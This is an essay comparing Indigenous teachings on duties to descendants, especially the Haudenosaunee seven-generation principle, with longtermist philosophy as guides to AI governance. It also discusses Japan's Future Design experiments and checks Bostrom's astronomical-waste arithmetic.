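# Indigenous intergenerational responsibility and longtermism as guides to AI governance

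## What is being compared, and why AI governance raises the question

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of the present. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the name in 2017, and many longtermists count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the gravest dangers to that future. Indigenous peoples have much older teachings about what the living owe to their descendants, based on kinship, place and the repair of damaged relationships. Both longtermists and Indigenous thinkers ask governments and companies to consider effects well beyond the next election or product launch. They differ over the reasons for doing so and over how to weigh dangers to people who do not yet exist. These differences matter in practice for AI governance because choices about how to build and use AI may bind people long after those who made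 them have died.

### Indigenous peoples and the variety of their thought

About 476 million Indigenous people live in 90 countries, according to the United Nations' *Honouring Indigenous Midwives* (2026). They make up less than 6 per cent of the world's population but at least 15 per cent of its poorest people, and they belong to some 5,000 different cultures. Any such count is approximate, because no UN body has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". The UN prefers to identify these peoples rather than define them. Its factsheet *Who are indigenous peoples?* gives most weight to whether a person identifies as Indigenous and the community accepts that person as a member. Other characteristics include continuity with a society that existed before colonisation or settlement, strong ties to a territory, distinct institutions, language and beliefs, and a non-dominant place in the wider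 society. Examples include the Lakota of the United States, the Aymara of Bolivia, the Inuit, the Saami of northern Europe and the Māori of New Zealand.

The list includes distinct beliefs but doesn't specify any particular belief. It identifies peoples largely by their history and their position relative to a state, which gives no reason to expect them to agree about the future. Dialogue Earth's interview *Indigenous Peoples are not resisting the future* (2026) makes a similar point about politics. The yearbook it discusses, *The Indigenous World 2026*, has reports from 62 countries, each with its own local conditions.

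The philosopher Krushil Watene draws on several Indigenous traditions in *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*. She writes mainly from Māori philosophy, in which *whakapapa*, literally "to place in layers", is a record of relationships that goes back to the origins of the universe and includes people, animals, plants, rivers and land. She also discusses *minobimaatisiiwin*, an Anishinaabe idea of good living that depends on cooperation and justice between all beings; *allin kawsay*, a Quechua idea built on reciprocity with nature; *mabu liyan*, the Yawuru notion of well-being from north-western Australia; and *ubuntu*, the southern African idea that a person's humanity depends on a life lived in relation to others. Ubuntu fits the label "Indigenous" somewhat less well, since many who hold it belong to the majority populations of their countries, and the UN's criteria refer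 to non-dominant groups.

Watene finds that these ideas share the view that relationships are basic and that people flourish together or not at all. She attributes this view to "many (if not all)" Indigenous peoples, and the hedge seems right. Peoples who share an emphasis on relationships can still disagree about which relationships count and what they require in a hard case. Even within one people, knowledge can be local. Māori may give a plant species different names in different places, because the name records how the plant functions in each ecosystem.

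A claim about what "Indigenous thought" implies for AI therefore needs to be attributed to a particular people, teaching or named thinker. The comparison with longtermism is also lopsided, because longtermists are a fairly small group of writers who publish definitions for one another to criticise, while there are thousands of Indigenous peoples, many of whom pass on their ethics through ceremony, story and practice.

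### Longtermism and its vocabulary

Before 2017, the people most concerned with the far future had no name for their view. MacAskill (2019) recalls in *‘Longtermism’* that they tended to describe themselves as people interested in reducing existential risk. An existential risk is one that could annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is the obvious case, though a permanent global tyranny could also qualify. Humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so Greaves specifies in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe lies in dying out too early.

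MacAskill wanted a separate word for concern about the long-term future because a person can prioritize it without prioritizing the prevention of extinction, or the reverse. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century has good reason to prevent it for the sake of people already alive, whatever they think of the year 3000. Someone who cares about the year 3000 may choose to work on political institutions or people's values rather than on survival. A person can therefore fear AI greatly without being a longtermist.

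The word "longtermism" has also come to mean something weaker. MacAskill first defined it as the view that effects on the very long-run future are the most important determinant of the value of what we do today. He later called that view "strong longtermism" and kept the plain word for the milder view that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. He did this partly for tactical reasons, since he expected the mild version to attract wide support and conceded that even proponents find the strong one unintuitive. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, use almost the same mild definition. They contrast longtermism with ordinary long-term planning, which looks ahead decades or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away.

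MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves gave strong longtermism a more exact form. They propose that in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among the fairly small set with the best effects on the very long-run future. They judge "best" by what the chooser could expect beforehand. This is the axiological version, about which option is best. A deontic version makes the same claim about which option one ought to choose. In practice, the chooser would rank the options by their expected effects after some distant date, say in a thousand years, and use nearer effects only to decide among the top options. Longtermists disagree about how many decisions the thesis governs. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form, well short of the expansive claim that far-future effects settle nearly every choice.

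To compare options whose results are uncertain, longtermists usually turn to expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, illustrate it with a lottery ticket that has a 1 per cent chance of winning £300:

Win: 0.01 × £300 = £3
Lose: 0.99 × £0 = £0

The ticket's expected value is £3, although no holder ever receives £3. Longtermists apply the same arithmetic to future lives instead of pounds, which produces the very large figures their case depends on.

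### AI governance

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) uses "AI governance" to mean the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, and the policy and research efforts to make it go well. His earlier slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), separate a descriptive sense of governance, the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, from a normative sense, in which good governance is usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. These qualities can conflict. A small expert body might be effective because it acts quickly against a dangerous system, but do so without consulting any of the people its decision affects.

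Longtermists have reason to care about AI governance because an early mistake could persist for a very long time. AI systems may come to make important decisions on behalf of individuals and governments, as Greaves and colleagues argue, and because their code can be copied, they could outlast any particular machine. Greaves and colleagues propose raising the chance that such systems are aligned with "the right values". They do not say in that passage who would decide which values are right, and that omission matters to much of what follows.

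By October 2026, long-run AI risk had attracted public and philanthropic money for some years, and incidents during 2026 had led developers to pause some of their own training. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, traced part of the money up to September 2025. It reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the task of making systems pursue the goals people intend. A separate British programme, the Alignment Project, had backing from governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropic funders. The paper also cites, in order to criticise them, two forecasts that help explain the spending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning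 a system with general cognitive abilities. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had estimated that the effective cognitive labour of AI models was growing more than twentyfold a year. Altman's forecast deserves some discount because it concerns his own company. But funders and governments had begun to act on the possibility that such forecasts were right, so how to weigh that possibility is a policy matter.

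### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about the far future tend to combine three questions: how far ahead to look, why we have a duty to the future, and who has the authority to decide. A person's answer to one does not determine their answers to the others.

Longtermists do not always look further ahead than Indigenous thinkers. Many writers credit the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of six nations in north-eastern North America, with a teaching often traced to its Great Law of Peace. The Spinoff's *We are all ancestors in training* describes it as a rule to weigh every significant decision by its effect seven generations on. At 25 years to a generation, that is 175 years, which is past the hundred-year line that Greaves and colleagues are willing to draw between the short and the long term, but far short of the thousand years in the more exact definition. In Watene's account,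 Māori whakapapa reaches as far forward as anyone can imagine.

The two accounts differ more clearly on why we have duties to future people. Greaves and colleagues hold that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens. They ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences, and they think it clear that one should save the two. Who the victims are and how they are related to the rescuer make no difference in the example. For Watene, the duty begins with relationships. Present people carry the hopes of their ancestors, and in turn depend on their descendants to carry their own hopes forward and to decide how to remember them. Descendants therefore hold a kind of power over the living, whereas discussions of justice between generations sometimes start from their powerlessness.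 The number of future people also matters differently in the two accounts. On the longtermist argument, twice as many future people means twice as much at stake, other things being equal, but it is far from obvious that a duty to one's descendants doubles when their number does.

Future people cannot vote, consent or object, so living people must speak for them. Longtermism in its basic form is a view about what matters and is compatible with many answers about who should decide, although *Essays on Longtermism* does discuss the design of political and legal institutions. Watene starts with the question of who should decide. She argues that policy-makers have tended to treat Indigenous and other local communities as passive recipients of policy when they are agents capable of setting it. One of her examples is a *rāhui*, a temporary restriction on human activity in response to a threat of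 serious harm. When a disease was killing kauri trees in the Waitākere forest near Auckland, the tribal community Te Kawerau ā Maki restricted people's access so that the forest could recover. The people with the closest relationship to the forest made the decision and accepted the burden it placed on them. This model is harder to apply to AI, because a system may affect every community at once and no single people has a relationship to it like that of Te Kawerau ā Maki to its forest.

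### Less attention, or another way of weighing

Critics of the longtermist case about AI make two claims that readers often confuse. Some critics hold that long-run AI risk deserves less attention because it is too improbable or too vague to compete with the harm AI does now. Others object to how longtermists weigh the risk, without saying how much attention it would receive under a better method.

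A person can hold either claim without the other. Greaves and colleagues grant that "not every lottery ticket is worth buying", and that their case depends on the numbers. Someone who accepts expected value entirely, but thinks that no available policy would change the odds of an AI catastrophe, will give the subject less attention. A critic of expected value, meanwhile, might end up more cautious than the longtermists. Under a rāhui, for example, a community can close a forest in response to a serious threat without first multiplying a probability by a number of lives. A regulator who treated AI the same way might stop a system that would pass an expected value calculation.

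Loi and colleagues object almost entirely to method. They accept that future individuals matter and that long-term AI risks are real, but they criticise what they call a particular approach to moral mathematics. One of their complaints is that the odds of AGI come from polling experts about something that has never happened, whereas the odds of a coin toss come from repeated trials. They also suspect that the models favour dangers with short causal chains. Human rights violations could erode democracy and ruin cooperation between states, leaving humanity unable to meet a threat to its existence, and Loi and colleagues consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. Finally, they hold that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh a basic right.

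The objection about probability is weaker than these authors need it to be, because it applies to any forecast of an unprecedented event, including their own forecast that rights violations will lead to collapse. They also concede that the suspected bias needs empirical study. The objection about rights is more fundamental, because if it is correct, better estimates would not repair the method. Yet even these authors do not always keep the two claims separate. They close by denying that humanity's survival of "an abstract future intelligence" is what is at stake, which is a judgement about the importance of the risk. They also define longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions, which is the strong version. A mild longtermist could accept much of their criticism.

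The usual ways of dividing up the AI debate make the confusion easier. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes three rival camps: those who warn of existential risk, accelerationists who want to free AI development from regulation, and critical scholars who put surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias first. The categories are coarse, since the paper uses one manifesto-style text for each camp, and it explicitly leaves Indigenous groups for later research. A reader with only these three camps to choose from might group Indigenous thinkers with the critical scholars, because dispossession is a present harm as well as a past one. That may be accurate for some of them, but it assumes that their disagreement with longtermists is about how much the distant future matters. A tradition that traces its relations forward as far as anyone can imagine is unlikely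 to hold that the distant future matters little.

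## Seven-generation thinking, from the Great Law of Peace to experiments with imaginary descendants

The Haudenosaunee teaching about the seventh generation is probably the best-known Indigenous idea about the distant future. Environmental campaigners, schoolteachers and longtermists such as MacAskill cite it. *What is the Seventh Generation Principle?*, an article by Indigenous Corporate Training, reports that companies also use it to sell everything from dish soap to cars. The article dates the first record of the principle to the writing of the Great Law of Peace, the Haudenosaunee constitution, somewhere between 1142 and 1500. But the Great Law was passed down orally, nobody put it into English until the nineteenth century, and the familiar sentence about the seventh generation does not appear in the transcriptions.

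### An oral constitution and its written versions

The Great Law united the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca, five nations of what is now New York State. The Tuscarora joined as the sixth early in the eighteenth century. Haudenosaunee tradition credits the Law to Dekanawida, the Peacemaker, and to Hiawatha, who spoke for him. Parker (1916) explains in *The Constitution of the Five Nations* that certain chiefs made it their business to learn the Law and passed it on by speech. To help them remember it, they used belts and strings of wampum, or shell beads, each of which stood for a particular law. Many of the belts disappeared over time, and in 1898 the Six Nations of New York made the University of the State of New York the keeper of the rest.

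Parker, an archaeologist at the New York State Museum, worked mainly from two manuscripts that came to light in 1910 on the Six Nations reserve in Ontario. Seth Newhouse, a Mohawk, had assembled one of them in English, and Albert Cusick, an Onondaga-Tuscarora authority on the Law, spent more than a month correcting it. The chiefs of the Six Nations council compiled the other. Parker claimed only that the corrected Newhouse text was about as accurate as a free translation could be. Newhouse had cut every mention of the Long House, a central symbol of the confederacy, because some older chiefs said that the prophet Handsome Lake had attached his own religious teachings to it. Chief John Gibson, who helped to review the council's manuscript, later dictated one of the other versions of the Law, which did not appear in English until 1992.

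Murphy, in *About the Iroquois Constitution*, reproduces Parker's text as numbered articles, and Indian Time (2009), a Mohawk newspaper, has printed the same text. The number seven appears in article 28, where the other chiefs tell a new chief that his skin must be "seven spans" thick, so that anger and criticism cannot hurt him. A span is the width of an outstretched hand, or about nine inches. In the same speech, they then tell him to cast self-interest aside and to keep in view the coming generations as well as the present one, "even those whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground".

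Other articles refer to posterity. Article 57 compares the five nations to five arrows bound together, and directs them to legislate "for the interest of future generations". Article 61 concerns a great calamity that threatens the generations "rising and living". Someone climbs the symbolic tree at the centre of the confederacy, looks in every direction and calls out a warning. The chiefs then meet and establish the facts before the people take shelter. The written Law thus gives good support for a duty to the unborn, but none of these passages sets a number of generations.

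The duty also has a boundary, since Article 28 refers to the unborn "of the future Nation", and other articles allow the confederacy to make war on a foreign nation that refuses its peace three times. Parker reports that the Haudenosaunee broke up the Erie, the Neutral and the Huron and absorbed the survivors into their own towns. Their descendants became Haudenosaunee, and the chiefs presumably owed them the same care as other Haudenosaunee. But nothing in the text suggests that chiefs had to give an enemy nation's unborn the same weight as their own, as longtermists would require.

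### Lyons's statement and the charge of modern invention

Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga Nation, did much to popularize the sentence about the seventh generation. According to Native Nations Institute's *Great Tribal Leaders of Modern Times*, he gave up a successful career as a commercial artist in New York City in the late 1960s, when the clan mothers asked him to come home. In *An Iroquois perspective* (1980), he called looking ahead "one of the first mandates given us as chiefs" and wrote that every decision had to relate to the welfare of the seventh generation to come. He then asked readers, among other questions, "Where are you taking them? What will they have?"

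In a talk at Pace University (Lyons 2011, *Scanno*), Lyons again calls service to the seventh generation the mandate of the Onondaga and Haudenosaunee councils of chiefs. He presents it as a duty that comes with the office, and people who don't hold that office don't necessarily have the duty in the same form. Most statements of longtermism, by contrast, address anyone with money or a career to direct.

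Lyons's wording is sometimes stronger than that of the written Law. Article 28 asks a chief to consider the present and the coming generations together. In a passage quoted on PBS's *Ely Parker 1844-1865*, Lyons has the Peacemaker tell the chiefs not to think of themselves, their families or even their own generation, but to decide on behalf of the seven generations to come. Taken literally, this puts the future first, much as strong longtermism does, but with a different aim. The chiefs are to act so that those generations "may enjoy what you have today", and a lecture published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics uses almost the same phrase. A council could meet this standard by handing on the land, water and peace it inherited, with no further duty to make the future as populous or as good as possible.

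*Seventh Generation Sustainability*, an essay by Peter Wood published by the National Association of Scholars, an American academic group, argues that the seven-generation principle is recent. Wood begins with Seventh Generation, Inc., a Vermont company that sells detergent and nappies. Its founders took the name from a Native American employee, who told them that the Great Law requires leaders to consider, in every deliberation, how their decisions will affect "the next seven generations". Wood searched the text of the Great Law and found no such words. A Wikipedia page that quoted a similar line cited only the company's own president. He suspects the principle is "a modern myth", which perhaps began when somebody misremembered the seven spans.

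Wood is right that the quotation should not be printed as the text of the Great Law. His wider suspicion has less support. He says that he is asking open questions and that he wrote without access to his library. The company cannot be the origin of the idea, since Lyons's chapter appeared in 1980 and the company dates from later in that decade. Absence from a transcription also proves less about an oral law than about a written one. For example, Newhouse left the Long House out of his manuscript, although the Haudenosaunee had one.

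Still, the gaps in the manuscripts don't show whether the teaching is old. A teaching that chiefs passed on by speech for centuries could leave the same written record up to 1980 as one that somebody framed in the 1970s. Lyons does echo the older text in places. He has said that people should plant their feet carefully because the faces of future generations look up from beneath the ground, an image also found in article 28. That suggests he was speaking from within the tradition, though he could also have known the image from Parker's book. There are also fewer independent sources than the number of quotations suggests, because the chapter, the Pace talk, the PBS page and a passage for schoolchildren in Manitoba Education's *First Peoples and the Land* all go back to him.

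Historians have no good evidence that the number seven was part of Haudenosaunee belief before Europeans arrived, and only late evidence for the wording of article 28. But anyone who wants to know what Haudenosaunee leaders regard as their duty today can rely on the people who hold the offices. Orion describes the clan mothers and sitting chiefs as "runners", who are responsible for keeping the Peacemaker's precepts alive and who discuss in council how to apply them. Article 16 of the Great Law also allows the chiefs to adopt a new provision when circumstances call for one, which is then called "Added to the Rafters". There is no record that they added the seventh generation in this way, but the article makes it hard to argue that a Haudenosaunee principle must be ancient to be genuine.

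Wood also has an objection that does not depend on history. He thinks the rule can only be a figure of speech, because nobody can know what an action will do in 150 years. The rule also does not settle whether to leave descendants a richer economy or more untouched resources. Americans enjoy the interstate highways because an earlier generation chose growth, and the seventh generation might regard a policy of restraint as negligence. This is a fair objection to treating the rule as a forecasting method. It has less force against a standard of preservation, since it is often easier to see that an action will poison a river than to know what would most benefit people in 2200. It would count more heavily against a longtermist who proposes to rank options by their effects after a thousand years.

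### Seven generations forward, or three each way

People who invoke seven generations count them in different ways. Lyons counts forward, so his seventh generation is 175 years away if a generation lasts 25 years. A council that met in 2026 would be thinking of people in about 2201. The distance would be 150 years if the council counted itself as the first generation, or 210 years if it did not and each generation lasted 30 years.

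The other count puts the speaker in the middle. David Wilkins, a Lumbee political scientist, sets it out in an essay for ICT, a Native American news outlet. The seven generations are one's great-grandparents, grandparents and parents, then one's own generation, then one's children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. On this count the reach is:

3 × 25 = 75 years back
3 × 25 = 75 years forward

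Counted from 2026, this version covers roughly 1951 to 2101. Adding 25 years for one's own generation again brings the total to 175 years, but less than half of that lies in the future. Seventy-five years is shorter than the century that Greaves and colleagues allow for ordinary long-term planning, so a person could follow this version faithfully without ever thinking about the long term in the longtermist sense.

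Wilkins credits Vine Deloria Jr. with the count that puts the present generation in the middle. Deloria was impatient with romantic uses of the phrase "seven generations". On his view, people must protect the generations they may know in person or through stories, songs and photographs, not "some imagined futuristic peoples two hundred years down the road". Wilkins applies this idea to disenrolment, in which some Native governments strip people of their citizenship. He puts the share of Native governments that do this at under 12 per cent. He argues that leaders who look only forward can lose sight of what they owe to the dead and to living relatives, and that both suffer when a nation expels a family.

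The evidence for the origin of this count is thin. Wilkins says that Deloria held it "as explained to him", but doesn't say who explained it. Deloria was not Haudenosaunee, and neither is Wilkins, who places Deloria's home at Standing Rock, a Sioux reservation on the northern plains. You Are Your Media's *Rethinking 7 Generations* (2012), a personal blog, presents the same arrangement as the blogger's own suggestion and mentions no source. Deloria died in 2005, so if Wilkins remembers correctly, the idea is older than the blog. Deloria is the earliest named person to whom anyone has attributed the count, but that is not enough to call it the original Haudenosaunee meaning, as some of its admirers would like to.

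It may still be the better guide for some purposes. People can partly foresee what their great-grandchildren will need, and a council that also had to answer to its great-grandparents would have a reason to keep old promises. But 75 years is too short a horizon for radioactive waste or climate change.

### How clan mothers choose and remove chiefs

A duty to the unborn is hard to enforce because the people who would complain of a breach do not exist yet. The Great Law deals with this by giving living people power over the chiefs, and most of that power belongs to women. In Murphy's text, each chief's title belongs to a particular family and descends through its women, now usually called clan mothers, who hold strings of wampum as proof of their right to it. When a title falls vacant, they meet and choose one of their sons, who must be trustworthy and honest and must manage his own affairs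 well. If the men of the clan object and put forward someone else, the chiefs of the clan decide between the two. The sister clans and then the confederate chiefs must also confirm the choice.

If a chief "has not in mind the welfare of the people" or disobeys the Law, men or women may begin his removal by coming to the council and rebuking him through the war chief, an officer who carries the people's messages there. If he ignores them, they warn him a second time and then a third. After the third warning, the war chiefs take away his title on the women's orders, lift the deer antlers that symbolise it from his brow and return them to the women. The other chiefs must accept the dismissal. The women then choose his successor.

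A harsher procedure applies when the council as a whole does wrong. If the chiefs take a course that the people have not approved and ignore three warnings from their women relatives, the matter goes to a general council of the women, and then to the men. The men may declare the seats vacant or club the chiefs to death. A chief can save himself by submitting before the war chief drops a bunch of black wampum.

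None of these articles mentions a chief who fails future generations. The link is an inference from article 28, which makes the coming generations part of a chief's responsibility, and from the rule that a chief can be removed for disobeying the Law. Under that rule, the clan mothers could warn a chief who sold land that his great-grandchildren would need. The constitution's text can't show whether they ever removed anyone for this reason. The Haudenosaunee Grand Council today has 50 chiefs from the original five nations, who still serve for life unless a clan mother recalls them. Forty-nine clan mothers oversee them, and the Tadodaho, who presides, is the only chief without a clan mother of his own.

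Those who speak for the future under this arrangement belong to particular families, and they may prefer their own descendants to other people's. The Law puts some limits on them. Women who wilfully refuse to fill a title lose it to a sister family, and only women who attend the council may correct a chief there. Each question also goes first to the Mohawk and Seneca chiefs, then to the Oneida and Cayuga, and then to the Onondaga, with unanimity as the aim. When a matter threatens the confederacy with "utter ruin", article 93 requires the chiefs to submit it to the people as a whole, even though governments are most tempted to leave decisions to a few experts when the danger is that great.

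### Future Design and the bargaining experiment

In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has tried to turn concern for future people into a procedure that researchers can test, in a programme he calls Future Design. In *Beginning of Future Design*, Saijo recalls a conversation about climate change and public debt, which one generation can leave to the next, at a restaurant in Amherst, Massachusetts, in March 2012, after he had given a seminar. He proposed that some living people should play an imaginary future generation and negotiate with everyone else. Another guest, Laura Stranlund, replied that the Iroquois had already done something like this. Saijo read about them online that night and found article 28. After he returned to Osaka, his colleagues named their monthly meeting the Seventh-Generation Study Group.

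The debt to the Haudenosaunee is therefore real, but smaller than people sometimes suppose. Saijo says he had the idea first and discovered the precedent minutes later, though he also told the Intergenerational Foundation that he designed his experiment only afterwards. He goes too far when he says that the Iroquois constitution prescribed a mechanism for becoming "people of the future". Under Article 28, every chief must keep the unborn in view, but nobody is asked to play the part of a descendant.

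The experiment in *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) took place at Kochi University of Technology in February and June 2014. The team recruited 210 students and analysed the decisions of 180, arranged in 12 chains that each represented a society. Each chain had five generations of three people, who entered the same room one generation after another. Each generation had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to divide the one it chose. Option A gave the first generation 3,600 yen and option B gave it 2,700. Choosing A reduced both options by 900 yen for the next generation, while choosing B left them unchanged.

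The students saw all the possible payoffs in advance, though they did not know how many groups would follow them. The table shows what happens when every group makes the same choice.

| Generation | Every group takes A (yen) | Every group takes B (yen) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| Second | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Third | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Fourth | 900 | 2,700 |
| Fifth | 0 | 2,700 |
| Total | 9,000 | 13,500 |

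Each group earns more by taking A, whatever earlier groups did, and no later group can reward or punish it. In an ordinary bargaining problem, by contrast, people may cooperate because they expect something in return. If the first group takes B, it gives up 900 yen, or 300 yen per member, to benefit people who cannot repay it.

Five chains played this version of the game. In the other seven, one member of each group drew a special card and was told to negotiate on behalf of later groups. That person's pay, like everyone else's, depended on how the present group divided its money. The instructions avoided the words "generation" and "chain" so that students would not guess what the researchers were studying.

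In the five chains without a spokesperson for the future, 7 of 25 groups (28 per cent) chose the sustainable option, compared with 21 of 35 (60 per cent) in the seven chains with one. When a spokesperson was present, the other group members also made more statements in favour of that option. The spokesperson's effect on the choice was largest in groups with few members whom a questionnaire had classed as prosocial, meaning inclined to share. Without a spokesperson, a group's choice depended heavily on how many prosocial members it had. When a spokesperson was present, groups with few prosocial members chose the sustainable option about as often as groups made up entirely of them.

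That is a large effect from a simple change, but the sample was small. The groups in a chain were not independent, because each could read its predecessors' decisions on a whiteboard and inherited the results. So the experiment really had 12 societies, and a couple of unusual first groups could have shifted the percentages a good deal. The 28 per cent also doesn't measure how selfish people are in general, since Kamijo and colleagues set the payments at a level where they expected about 70 per cent to take A. And the instruction to speak for later groups, even in neutral language, may have hinted at the answer the researchers hoped for.

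The game also removes the difficulty Wood raised. Students knew exactly how many yen the next group would gain or lose under each option, but a council deciding about a forest or a power station has no such precise knowledge of the effects on later generations. The "future" people in the game were fellow students who would arrive a few minutes later.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about Haudenosaunee government, because it tested a different institution. Under the Great Law, every chief has a duty to the unborn and holds office for life, though he can lose it if he ignores his relatives' warnings. In Kochi, one student in three, chosen at random, had the duty for ten minutes, and nobody could remove a student who performed it badly. The future generations a chief must consider are also his own kin and people, whereas the students spoke for strangers. A closer test would tell all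 three members of a group to consider later groups, and would let someone outside the group dismiss them. If that version failed in a laboratory, it would not discredit the clan mothers, because their authority depends on lifelong relationships that a short experiment cannot recreate.

### Later tests and the town of Yahaba

The same circle of researchers has done much of the follow-up. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had people play alone and choose in 36 situations. Instead of a spokesperson, they used a procedure called "future ahead and back", in which participants take the standpoint of a future generation before making the real decision. They concluded that it led to more sustainable choices. This supports the idea that taking a future person's perspective changes decisions, but it does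 not replicate the 2014 result, because participants had no group to negotiate with. Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), again including Kamijo and Saijo, returned to deliberation in *Imaginary future generations*. Researchers have since applied the device to public policy, as in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*. Whether it works outside its original setting was still a research question in slides from a workshop at the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024).

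Yahaba, a town in Iwate Prefecture in northern Japan, was the first place to use Future Design in practice. Saijo learned of the town by chance in October 2014, from a television programme about a workshop there. A resident, Ritsuji Yoshioka, and his neighbours were trying to rescue an unsustainable water utility. Saijo asked a colleague, Keishiro Hara, to get in touch. The mayor later declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town", and Yoshioka and Hara took charge of drafting its comprehensive plan. Other local governments, including Matsumoto and Kyoto Prefecture, began to use the method for a city hall, traffic and ageing infrastructure.

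The Yahaba case is weaker evidence than the laboratory experiments, although it is closer to real government. Saijo's account gives no number of participants, no comparison group and no measure of whether the plan differed from one residents would have drawn up without imagining themselves as descendants. It does show that a mayor and some residents found the method worth adopting. The town may also have been unusually favourable to the method, since Yoshioka's workshop on the water utility, which ran without imaginary descendants, was under way before Saijo's group arrived.

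## The longtermist argument from the size of the future

The residents of Yahaba who imagined themselves as descendants spoke for the future of one town, while longtermists want to take account of everyone who may ever live. Their case depends on how many people that might be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and Greaves and MacAskill made it more rigorous in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). It has four premises: a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, welfare adds up across people, the future could hold an enormous number of people, and some things we can do now would change their prospects for a very long time. Critics have disputed all four, and much of the dispute depends on arithmetic that a reader can check.

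### Bostrom's count of lost lives

Most stars shine on nobody, though an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with worthwhile lives. Bostrom treats every year in which this doesn't happen as a loss and tries to measure it. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). He supposes that engineers could one day get 10⁴² computer operations a second out of each star, and that 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough to simulate a human mind. The number of minds that could run at the same time is then:

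10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each life lasts a century, a hundred years of delay means losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ every second. Bostrom also gives an estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person. With 10 billion biological humans around each star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could delay the settlement of space by years or decades at most. A catastrophe that prevented settlement altogether would lose everything. He therefore judges that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would outweigh a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion years. Writers often use "astronomical waste", the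 phrase in his title, for the loss from extinction as well. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term reserves it for the loss from delay and suggests "astronomical stakes" for the loss from failing to expand, or from expanding badly.

This argument for putting safety before speed depends on counting people who would never exist if humanity died out. Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist in any case. For her, extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of 6 billion lives, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease that would not outweigh everything else. If she thought rapid progress might keep some living people alive long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, she would also have a reason to hurry. Someone who wants fast AI development because it might cure people who are ill today has a similar reason.

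### Checking the "one billionth of one billionth" claim

Bostrom returned to the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). His conservative estimate there, which leaves out space settlement and simulated minds, is 10¹⁶ future lives. He infers that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives, a passage that Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes in order to criticise it. The multiplication is correct:

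10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

The better-known claim uses a larger estimate of 10⁵⁴, for a civilisation that runs minds on computers. Suppose that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would still equal saving a billion lives 100 billion times over. The steps are:

Reduction in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
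Expected future lives: 0.01 × 10⁵⁴ = 10⁵²
Value of the reduction: 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁵² = 10³² lives
Value that Bostrom states: 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives

The claim is too low by a factor of a trillion, given his own figures. If the 10⁵⁴ counts years of simulated life rather than lives, then at a hundred years per life the product is 10³⁰, which is still ten billion times what he states.

The discrepancy doesn't weaken his conclusion, because correct arithmetic would have made the reduction in risk look even more valuable. But it is a little worrying that a factor of a trillion makes no practical difference. With numbers this large, almost any evidence about how well a policy works would leave the recommendation unchanged.

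### Premises and population estimates

Greaves and MacAskill try to avoid depending on such extremes. They limit their thesis to "the most important decision situations facing agents today". They argue that these include a society or philanthropist deciding how to spend money when any cause is eligible, and a person choosing a career. In these situations, they claim, the options close to the best overall do far more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future may begin only 100 years from now. They look only for far-future benefits that people can obtain without net harm in the near future.

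Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails if welfare is discounted even modestly each year merely because it comes later. At a discount of 1 per cent a year, for example, a life 1,000 years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. They report that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting. Support for this view is weaker among economists, and Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey in which only 38 per cent of the specialists agreed.

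The premise about adding up welfare can be relaxed more easily. Greaves and MacAskill assume total utilitarianism for their calculations, so the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare. Bostrom makes a somewhat weaker assumption. He allows that a good life may consist of relationships, character or beauty as well as pleasure, but he requires that one person's good life not count for less because many other people have good lives too.

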